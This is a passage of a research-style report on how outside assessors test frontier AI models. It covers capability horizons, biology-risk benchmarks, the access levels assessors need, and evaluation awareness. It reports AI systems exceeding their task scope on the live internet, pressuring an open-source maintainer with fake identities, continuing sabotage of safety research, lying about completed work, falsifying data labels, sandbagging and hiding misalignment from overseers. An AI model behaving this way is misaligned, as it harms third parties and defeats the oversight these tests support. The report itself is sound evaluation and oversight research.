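The ceiling also limits what METR can conclude. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Even the top of that range was low enough for METR to use in support of a judgement of low risk. METR could not rule out much from the horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol.

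On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new task suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

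The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks test something the original suite could not, because a computer cannot check the answers.

Results from inside OpenAI suggest that this difference is large. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, by October 2026 its agents succeeded on an estimated 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These figures would put the 50% horizon for OpenAI's research work at around two or three hours. A model with a 40-hour horizon on METR's curve and a β of 0.6 should succeed on about 90% of three-hour tasks and 84% of six-hour tasks.

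Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that extrapolating METR's horizon badly overestimates what AI can do in real research. He is right that the horizon should not be read as a forecast of useful work in a company. But OpenAI's measurement differs from METR's in several ways at once: OpenAI estimated both the human times and the success rates, its staff know their own projects far better than METR's contractors know METR's tasks, and its tasks are less clearly specified. METR's number is more useful for comparing models under fixed conditions, while OpenAI's is more useful for judging how much of OpenAI's own research AI can already do.

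### SecureBio's biology tests

SecureBio assesses how much a model could help someone misuse biology. It has no single scale like the time horizon. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, describe the aim as moving beyond testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it expands harmful capabilities. SecureBio gives models difficult questions, has them carry out multi-step computational work as agents, and lets its own biologists question them freely.

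One of SecureBio's question sets, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers practical laboratory work with viruses, especially troubleshooting experiments. Some questions involve images, and many require tacit knowledge. SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material but chose methods with both peaceful and harmful uses, so the test still measures a skill that an attacker would need.

In April 2026, SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. The newer one scored 52.0% on the virology test, higher than any model SecureBio had tested before and any of the human experts. SecureBio reports an uncertainty of ±0.3 points, which probably reflects only the variation between repeated runs. Treating the test's 322 questions as a sample of all the virology questions SecureBio could have asked gives a standard error of up to √(0.52 × 0.48/322), or about 2.8 points. METR's intervals are wider partly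 because they account for the choice of tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol then scored about 54% without OpenAI's Codex harness, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. A two-point gain on the same questions is modest evidence that the model is better at virology in general. Sol improved more on World-Class Bio, which tests knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. It scored 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5. However, the version of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested in April scored 53.2%, almost 15 points below Sol, so a change in the older model or in the test setup must account for some of that difference.

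Question sets lose their value if the answers leak into a model's training data. SecureBio keeps a private holdout set of tasks and regularly compares models' scores on it with their scores on the rest. If a model does much better on the tasks that others have seen, it may have learned the answers. With 100 holdout questions and a score near 50%, the standard error of the holdout score is about five points, so only a gap of ten points or more would be strong evidence of this.

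SecureBio also puts canary strings in its tests. These unique pieces of text make a leaked copy easy to find. When it runs private tests for developers, it does not give them the solutions, and it reports only summary scores so that they cannot optimise for particular tasks. Its terms forbid developers from training on any part of its tests.

The results depend on the tested version's safeguards as well as on the questions. For the GPT-5.5 assessment, OpenAI switched off the filters that screen biological requests, but the model still had its refusal training. On a protein-design workflow, it refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions about its skill.

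Dropping the refused attempts does not fully solve this, for the same reason that dropping METR's cheated runs did not. Anthropic's Opus 4 refused to answer more than 90% of the questions in a test on human pathogens and did better than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered, which may have been the easier ones. Counting every refusal as zero can underestimate how much help a model gives, because GPT-5.5 sometimes refused and then provided part of the solution.

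For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also gave SecureBio a "railfree", or helpful-only, version. This version set a new record on a test of evading DNA suppliers' screening, reliably finding a known method that would be inconvenient in practice. The launch version refused the task. If SecureBio had tested only the launch version, it would have learned that the refusal worked but not what someone could do after getting past the refusal.

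The manual sessions produced less comparable results but covered things the tests missed. Three biologists spent about 22 hours with the two versions of GPT-5.5. One of them gave the model a set of samples and a research aim, and it proposed experiments that largely matched those in a real, unpublished study. In another session, it misread a paper and defended the mistake until the biologist pointed it out. SecureBio's staff found that GPT-5.6 Sol could meaningfully help experts with work that has harmful uses, although it still needed human judgement.

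### How the findings compare with OpenAI's

OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 Sol as "High" in biology and chemistry. SecureBio did not assign a level, but its results point the same way, since Sol beat every human expert on each of SecureBio's four question sets. OpenAI runs its capability tests at maximum reasoning effort, and SecureBio used the highest setting when it tested GPT-5.5 on its questions.

But a model that outscores the experts may still be unable to do their research. At its highest reasoning level, Sol passed only 28.7% of the problems on GeneBench-Pro, OpenAI's own benchmark of less tangible scientific reasoning in biology.

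OpenAI's "High" level concerns help to novices, but SecureBio was also worried about help to experts. After testing GPT-5.5, SecureBio thought that the model's refusals probably limited its help to novices, since its answers tended to stay conceptual, but that this conceptual advice could still help an experienced person plan. Both assessments could be right, since OpenAI judged the model's capability and SecureBio judged its behaviour with refusal training in place.

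They disagree more about the safeguards. After Sol's limited release, SecureBio tested it on BioTIER, a set of prompts that experts sorted by whether a model should answer or refuse them. Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%. OpenAI argues that causing severe harm requires succeeding at a chain of steps, and that its safeguards would stop an attacker who completes one of them.

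Suppose an attacker needs answers to five high-risk prompts and Sol refuses each independently 66% of the time. The chance of getting all five answers on the first try is 0.34⁵, or about 0.5%. If the attacker can try each prompt three times, the chance rises to about 18%. Real refusals are not independent, and OpenAI also has systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations and might catch the repeated attempts. OpenAI's argument could therefore still hold despite the BioTIER result, but it depends heavily on that monitoring, which BioTIER does not test.

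On AI self-improvement, METR concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. OpenAI made the stronger claim that Sol was below "High", the lower of the two levels. METR's conclusion is compatible with that claim but does not confirm it. METR could not rely on its own time-horizon measurement, so it used the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if METR's own tasks had produced a clear result.

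### What STREAM asks a report to tell its readers

Readers can weigh these comparisons only because the reports mention details such as the harness, the safeguards and the treatment of refusals. STREAM, the standard used earlier to compare three developers' biology reports, is a checklist of what a report should disclose. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. The group includes staff from METR and SecureBio.

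| Part of the report | What the reader should learn |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The capability and threat that the test concerns; any result that would rule the capability in or out; an example question and response |
| Construction and scoring | The number and type of questions; the scoring method; how the testers wrote and checked the grading criteria; who or what did the grading |
| Elicitation | The exact model version; the safeguards active during the test; the techniques for drawing out performance |
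| Model performance | Representative scores; the uncertainty and number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Baseline | Who the human comparison group were and how they performed, or why there was no such group |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion and its evidence; what would have falsified it; expected performance in the near future; the time available to interpret results before release; notable disagreements |

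The experts in SecureBio's baseline often answered only part of a test, so a claim that a model beat them all can rest on small samples. On World-Class Bio, one expert outscored GPT-5.5 but had answered only two questions.

STREAM covers chemical and biological benchmarks, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly simple to extend to areas such as AI self-improvement. METR's report on Sol would do well on STREAM's criteria for uncertainty and for results under other conditions, since it gives all three scorings and intervals for two of them. It would do less well on threat relevance, because METR did not name a horizon that would have changed its conclusion about automated research.

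Some of the required details, such as an example question about a dangerous technique, could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving such details out of the report, showing them to an independent third party such as a government institute, and including a statement from that party in the report.

STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer or assessor could answer every question on the checklist about a test that measures the wrong skill. The summary checklist also has no separate question about cheating. A report could therefore give Sol's horizon as 11.3 hours, with an interval and the number of runs, and leave out the other two estimates unless its author thought to include them as alternative conditions.

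## Searching for unwanted behaviour without a fixed list of tests

Task suites measure what a model can do, but an assessor may also want to know what it will do on its own initiative, such as lying about its work or attacking a system it wasn't asked to attack. Evaluators call these tendencies propensities. They are harder to test than capabilities because assessors can't write tests for behaviour they haven't thought of.

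The assessor starts by holding long conversations with the model, or giving it loosely defined tasks with realistic tools, and then reads what it did. If something looks odd, she forms a hypothesis about the cause and builds a scenario in which she can change one factor at a time. For example, Apollo Research varied the goal in GPT-5's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the goal significantly influenced how deceptively the model behaved.

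The assessor then reads the model's reasoning traces, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, to see whether its reasons fit the hypothesis. She also looks for other explanations, such as the model misreading the instructions, the task being impossible, or the model recognising that it was being tested.

### An accident at UK AISI

UK AISI went through these steps in the summer of 2026, though it had not planned the first. In late July it compared an old cyber range with a new one in 122 runs across seven models. It had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case,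 an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

A scoring rule that checked only whether the agent had solved the range would have missed all of this. AISI had seen a milder version in its earlier tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that the model attempted to cheat in 12% of samples in those tests, and that on one impossible task it ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at AISI.

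Stories like this do not show how common the behaviour is, but AISI published enough data to work out rough rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. With so few runs, Sol's true rate under these conditions could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 15%. The runs were also not independent, since one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. AISI attributes most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent, and does not claim to know how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

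Willison (2026) describes the institute as having "accidentally attacked other companies" while testing models without their safety filters, which puts much of the responsibility on the tester. AISI accepts part of this criticism. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the range without leaving the intended scope. The prompt named some systems as out of scope, but OpenAI notes that it did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. But some agents went out of scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, so the faulty prompt does not fully explain the behaviour.

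### Repeating the behaviour in simulation

AISI could not study the behaviour further by letting agents act on real projects again, so in its scope test for GPT-6 Astra, other language models simulated every tool and website, including the internet access that seemed to have been left on. Earlier attempts at the simulated hacking challenge had failed.

When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. AISI then changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, and the count fell to 2 of 500, a drop too large to be explained by chance. Ambiguous instructions were evidently a large part of the cause, at least in the simulation. This only partly excuses the model, because a human security tester whose instructions did not mention the internet would not conclude that she could attack strangers' software.

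The reasoning traces rule out another innocent explanation, that Astra had forgotten the limits. In a subset of runs chosen because they were more likely to go wrong, it considered the scope every time and still often exceeded it. OpenAI also reports that Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, its reasoning identified the messages as automated.

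AISI could not settle whether Astra attacked because it knew the targets were fake. The model often considered that possibility and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that nothing is real, the test is much weaker evidence about its behaviour in real situations. AISI replies that in earlier incidents, models from other developers took real actions after wrongly saying that parts of their environment were simulated. A model's belief that it is in a test offers little protection if that belief can be wrong. AISI was running further experiments on this when OpenAI published the results.

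OpenAI's decoy test, built from some of the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark, gave a more reassuring result for Astra. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none. The two results for Astra are compatible, because avoiding two decoys inside an exercise differs from staying off a whole simulated internet. OpenAI warns that zero attacks on the decoys do not show that Astra would respect every boundary. Without AISI's test, though, a reader might have concluded that Astra stays within scope even on very hard tasks.

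When a behaviour is too rare to show up by itself, an assessor can start the model partway into it. AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol transcripts in which an agent had already begun to sabotage safety research, and watched what it did next. Sol actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs, and in 76% of those it reasoned about sabotage without telling the user. It never started sabotage in AISI's unprompted test. The 1% rate therefore applies to a situation that AISI set up, and nobody knows how often that situation would arise in real use.

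### Apollo's sandbagging test of GPT-5.5

AISI could see the unwanted actions in its logs. Sandbagging is harder to observe, because a model that fails on purpose gives the same wrong answers as one that lacks the skill. Apollo tests for it by asking a model the same questions with and without an incentive to do badly. If accuracy falls only when the incentive is present, the model had the skill and held it back. GPT-5, for instance, sometimes underperformed to avoid losing a capability that served a long-term goal.

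Apollo ran such tests on a near-final version of GPT-5.5 in 2026. On the two variants of Sandbagging QA, the model scored 100% with and without the incentive. On another test, Strategic Deception Capability Sandbagging, it had an incentive to score below 50% but scored 99.6%. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 was its first model not to sandbag on any of Apollo's tests of this type.

Apollo also graded how clearly the model's reasoning showed that it thought someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether its aims and behaviour match what its developers intend. On the second test, 52% of the samples with the incentive showed moderate or stronger awareness, compared with 0% of those without it. In some samples, the model called the test a "sandbagging/deception eval".

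The scores show that GPT-5.5 did not underperform in this setting. It showed clear awareness of the test in 52% of the samples. Even if every wrong answer fell in the other 48%, accuracy there would still be at least 1 − 0.004/0.48, or about 99.2%, so the model also did well when it did not say that it recognised the test. But it may have recognised the test without writing this down, so the scores cannot rule out that it behaved well only for that reason.

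The 0% suggests that the questions looked ordinary and that the incentive revealed the test. Apollo meant the incentive to change only the model's reason to fail, but in about half the samples it also changed how the model interpreted its situation. A model that never sandbags and one that would sandbag when it mattered could both score close to 100% on this test.

The result is therefore less reassuring if a model that would sandbag in earnest would often recognise this as a test. Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% estimate that her model is a sandbagger, and that an honest model always passes. If a sandbagging model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers her estimate to about 2%. If it would pass 80% of the time, her estimate falls only to about 17%. She could make the incentive stand out less by letting the model come across it during a long, ordinary task.

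The other results from the same assessment were more mixed. When Apollo gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, the model lied about having completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. It did not deceive on any of the other tests of covert action. On tests that called for sabotage, its mean score was 0.67, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier model, and it beat the human comparison group on all the hardest tasks that had one. Apollo reported no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the earlier models it had tested. This is reassuring only if the earlier models posed little risk.

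### Later assessments and the problem of awareness

Apollo has since met the same difficulty with other models. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a May 2026 assessment of Meta's Muse Spark, which had the highest rate of evaluation awareness that Apollo had observed up to then. In February, Apollo had declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic explained in that model's system card that Apollo had seen a lot of stated evaluation awareness in preliminary tests and did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments.

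In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had expressed awareness of being tested in 16% of Apollo's samples, against 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, and that Sol's accuracy had not dropped when Apollo gave it a reason to answer wrongly. But the lower rate may only mean that Sol had stopped saying what it noticed. In about 70% of samples from one sandbagging assessment, Sol was also completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring. A wrong guess can distort a result as much as a right one, because the model may be responding to a test that does not exist.

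Awareness rates are also hard to compare between reports. For GPT-5.5, Apollo reported 22.1% in its assessment of that model, 43% in the comparison with Sol and 27.7% in a later comparison with Astra. The versions, reasoning settings or scenarios presumably differed, so none of these rates is a fixed property of the model.

Apollo had three days to assess Astra. In one of its six test environments, Astra worked as a research assistant on a simulated study of AI welfare, and Apollo tested whether it would falsify data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run the test only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification from Astra.

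Apollo then ran 20,000 controls in which the prompts explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare, and Astra produced no false labels. The original rate would have produced about 34, so the explanation almost certainly changed the model's behaviour. In some conversations after the original runs, Astra repeated its false claims to a human or did not correct them.

This is a good answer to the complaint that such assessments collect anecdotes, but it does not solve the problem of models knowing they are being tested. Astra expressed this awareness in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo therefore said that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. Transformer reported that Apollo had concluded its tests were "somewhat useless", which seems too strong, since the 17 falsified runs and the effect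 of the explanation are still findings. Awareness weakens the reassuring results most, because a model that knows it is being tested has a reason to behave well.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo and OpenAI reported that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being evaluated. The study also tested a training method that sharply reduced covert actions, but the models' awareness of being evaluated made it difficult to tell how much of the improvement was real.

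In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR concluded that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. METR had this concern because OpenAI had told it about incidents in which Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, and because METR had itself seen Sol reason about the test environment. METR thinks that distinguishing a well-behaved model from an evasive one requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

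More realistic scenarios should help. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees' past work, letting each model take the next turn while a language model simulated the tools. Astra showed awareness in 9.6% of these runs, far less than in Apollo's scenarios, although Apollo measured awareness differently. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. The simulation was fairly convincing. When a judge model had to pick the real transcript out of a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. An outside assessor would need the developer's records of real use to run this kind of test.

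### Looking for a known secret

None of these assessments shows how much the assessors missed, because nobody knows what was there to find. To test how much assessors miss, researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) trained a model to have a secret aim and challenged teams who did not know the aim to discover it, as described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

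The aim was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit all but a few of these biases. The model also exploited the ones that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned the general aim and not just a list of habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the aim when asked.

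Four teams had three days to investigate the model. They knew it might have a worrying objective but not what the objective was. Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they probed the model's behaviour, searched the training data and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

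This result is encouraging for the approach and suggests that access matters, but only four teams took part. If one team had been bound to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the restricted team. The game was also easier than a real assessment in one respect, because the training data contained documents describing the biases the model exploited. If a model picked up a bad aim by accident, its training data would probably contain no such description.

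Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) later replaced the human teams with an AI agent in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, giving it similar tools and the same model to investigate. The agent found the hidden aim in 13% of single investigations. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations, the rate rose to 42%. The three human teams with full access did much better, but the agent can easily repeat its search on every new model.

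*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, is a benchmark of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including excessive deference to users and secret political loyalties. Asking the models directly does not reveal the behaviour. An investigator agent did best with tools that needed no access to the model's internals, especially those in which a second model generated many varied prompts. Some interpretability tools worked well alone but did not help the agent much, perhaps because it could not identify which of their outputs mattered.

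These results are consistent with the experiment with four teams, in which people used the internal tools and also had the training data. They suggest that more access is not enough if the assessor cannot use it well. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that hidden behaviours were easier to uncover when researchers had planted them through synthetic documents rather than demonstrations. The objective in the original game came partly from such documents, so its success rate may be higher than assessors would usually achieve.

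Anthropic also released an auditing tool called Petri in October 2025. The assessor describes a situation in a few sentences, and an AI auditor plays the user, simulates the tools and adapts to what the tested model does. Another model then scores the transcripts. Assessors can try hundreds of situations with little effort, but they still have to think of them or ask a model to do so. The simulated tools also sometimes return wrong results. UK AISI used its own version of Petri for the scope test of Astra, and some of the errors that Astra noticed in that test came from the simulated tools.

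### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its in-house safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results on the same day in August. Both exercises were open-ended in this report's sense because each company chose its own methods. OpenAI (2025) called the exchange the first of its kind.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic looked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, attempts at self-preservation, help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests and oversight, using simulated settings with some of the safeguards outside the model switched off. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were aligned as well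 as or better than its own models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, the general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed some concerning behaviour, especially around misuse.

OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Its clearest finding was that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one factual test when they were unsure, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more of them and made more mistakes. A user may prefer a cautious model for medical questions and a bolder one for brainstorming, so neither approach is plainly better. VentureBeat reports that both companies found reasoning models resistant to jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse.

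Such comparisons favour the company that writes the tests. It designs them around failures that it has worried about in its own models and has often trained those models to avoid. Anthropic's finding that o3 did as well as its own models or better went against this bias, so it is more credible than the criticisms of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Those criticisms may still be correct, but they come from tests that OpenAI's models had not been through before.

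## The access, information and time an assessor needs

In Anthropic's hidden-objective game, the only team that failed was the one that could only talk to the model. An assessor may choose any method, but many methods need something that only the developer can provide. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides these needs into access to the model, information about it, and time.

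### What each kind of model access allows

An assessor may receive the version that the developer plans to release or an early checkpoint, a snapshot from partway through development. A checkpoint lets her start sooner, but her results may not hold if the developer keeps changing the model. If she can test the model both with and without its safeguards, she can see how much they achieve. The model's reasoning traces help her tell a refusal or a deliberate failure from a lack of skill.

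All of this is black-box access, meaning the assessor sends prompts and reads what the model writes without seeing its computation. She can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. A model with a backdoor, for example, behaves normally until a prompt contains a particular trigger, which she is unlikely to guess.

With grey-box access, an assessor can see or change some of the model's workings. Log-probabilities show how likely the model was to choose each next token, which makes small tests more precise. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of picking the right answer to each of 100 multiple-choice questions. If the assessor runs the test once, the randomness in the model's choices gives the score a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 points. She would need 24 runs to reduce this to one point. With log-probabilities, she can read the 60% from one run. Log-probabilities help less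 when the model reasons before it answers, because its chance of being right then depends on the reasoning it wrote in that run.

Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning the model on the assessor's own data, which gives a more reliable upper bound on the model's abilities than prompting does.

White-box access adds gradients, control over the fine-tuning objective, and all of the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. Gradients show how small changes to the input or the model's parameters would change the output, so a program can use them to guide its search for a prompt that breaks the safeguards. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists methods that need at least a partial view of the internals. An assessor can look for gradient patterns that point to a backdoor, erase a concept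 from the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes, or push the activations in a direction that makes the model more cautious.

### Information and time

Information about the model helps the assessor interpret what she sees. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams with code. The drawing would be less impressive if the training data contained many similar drawings of animals.

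Besides the training data, a developer can share more or less detail about the released model's tools, settings and safeguards, and about the developer's own test results. OpenAI once gave METR only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal findings. An assessor with the full reports and transcripts could check such a statement herself.

The time available largely determines whether assessors can develop new methods or have to use the ones they already have. In one to three weeks, they can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually can't design new methods, build a special harness or rerun tests that failed. One week may be too short even for an existing test, since METR's time-horizon suite usually takes at least one or two weeks.

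Charnock and colleagues suggest that deeper access can partly make up for a short assessment period. For example, log-probabilities reduce the number of runs an assessor needs. The benefit is limited because assessors usually need more time to use additional access. More documentation can't replace model access, as some backdoors would be very hard to find through prompts even if the assessor had the entire training dataset.

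### False negatives and false positives

An assessor may miss a dangerous capability (a false negative) if she can test only a version of the model that refuses harmful requests, or if she doesn't have time to build a good harness. The developer may then release the model with weaker safeguards than it needs.

Limited access can also produce false positives, in which the assessor overestimates the danger. If she doesn't know what was in the training data, she may mistake a memorised answer for a general skill. If she doesn't know which safeguards the released product will have, she may present a helpful-only version's abilities as available to any customer.

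Lack of time for repeat runs has a similar effect. Suppose an assessor tries ten tasks once each, and the model has a 5% chance of solving each one by luck. The chance of at least one lucky success is 40%. If she counts a task as solved only when the model succeeds twice in a row, the chance falls to about 2.5%.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine the three kinds of access into levels, each of which includes everything in the level below.

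| Level | Model access | Information | Time | When it may suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including checkpoints, helpful-only versions, reasoning traces and a switch for the filters | Topics in the training data; system prompt and tools; statements about internal tests; design and performance of the safeguards | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
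| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, sampling controls and the filters' responses | Settings used when the model runs; detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Full activations and gradients; fine-tuning with a custom objective; full access to the filters | Detailed contents of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts; safety datasets | More than 20 business days | A jump so large that the release depends on the results, or cases where privacy tools make white-box access safe |

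The levels would let an assessor describe her access with a short label, but groups already define them differently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, borrows the three labels but places raw reasoning traces and system prompts at AL2. Until groups agree on the definitions, an assessor should also list what she received.

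AL1 is more demanding than its description as black-box access with "minimal information" suggests. Charnock and colleagues consider it the minimum that the EU's code of practice on AI would accept as appropriate, yet many real assessments have given assessors less time than it requires.

### What assessors received

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared what developers had disclosed about outside testing of their recent models. Many of the figures come from the companies' own survey answers. The figures show the deepest access and the longest testing window that any assessor received, so other assessors may have had less. The table adds the testing window for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which comes from Charnock and colleagues, and an entry for GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, which comes from its system card.

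| Developer and model | Outside assessors | Model access | Testing window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI, Apollo | Pre-release snapshots | A week or less |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | METR, Apollo, SecureBio and others | Early checkpoints and final candidates; at most, a helpful-only version | Two to three weeks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not named | Black-box with filters off | Three to five weeks |
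| xAI, Grok 4 | Not named | At most, a helpful-only version | Over five weeks |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | CAICT, a research academy under a Chinese ministry | At most, a helpful-only version, with no limit on queries | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio, Apollo | SecureBio: several versions, one of them helpful-only | Apollo: three days |

The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The companies that reported the two longest testing windows did not name their assessors, so outsiders can't ask the assessors to confirm the figures. Only xAI's window clearly exceeds 20 business days, although Google's may too.

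For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received API access to the final model and the "railfree" version, raw reasoning traces, a guide to setting up Codex, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. This model access is close to AL1. Government institutes have sometimes received more. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK AISI and the US CAISI several versions of their safeguards, along with details of the safeguards' design and known weaknesses. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside assessor who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

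The start date of testing matters as well as its length. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI's outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. An assessor who finishes just before the public release may therefore find a problem that OpenAI's staff and systems have already faced for weeks. OpenAI was the only company in that index to disclose this timing. In the institute's earlier comparison, xAI and Z.ai said their outside tests came before broad internal use.

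### Apollo's case for deeper access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that black-box tests are becoming inadequate for detecting deception because a model may recognise a test without writing this down. Anthropic looked for unstated awareness of being tested in Claude Mythos Preview using probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. It found unstated awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words.

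Apollo's earlier study with OpenAI measured how awareness of being tested affects behaviour by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such thoughts. Ordinary API access does not allow this kind of editing. Anthropic has also suppressed the internal patterns associated with this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and found that certain kinds of misaligned behaviour increased somewhat.

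Apollo wants assessors to have at least raw reasoning traces, fine-tuning access, model versions with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools, and intermediate activations. If a developer can suppress a model's awareness of being tested in its own tests, Apollo wants outside assessors to have an equivalent way to do so. It also wants outside assessors to have the same kinds of access as the developer's internal evaluators, unless the developer can show that the assessors don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

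The o3 experiment supports Apollo's argument better than the probe figures do. A probe may respond to prompts that look artificial even if the model has not concluded that it is being tested. Suppressing internal patterns can also disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to whether it thinks it is being tested, so an assessor should compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size.

The control for suppressing awareness seems the easiest of Apollo's requests to grant. The developer has already built it and could offer it as a setting in the API without revealing any activations. Raw activations are more sensitive, and the AuditBench results suggest that they help only an assessor who can interpret them.

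### Leaks, cost and release schedules

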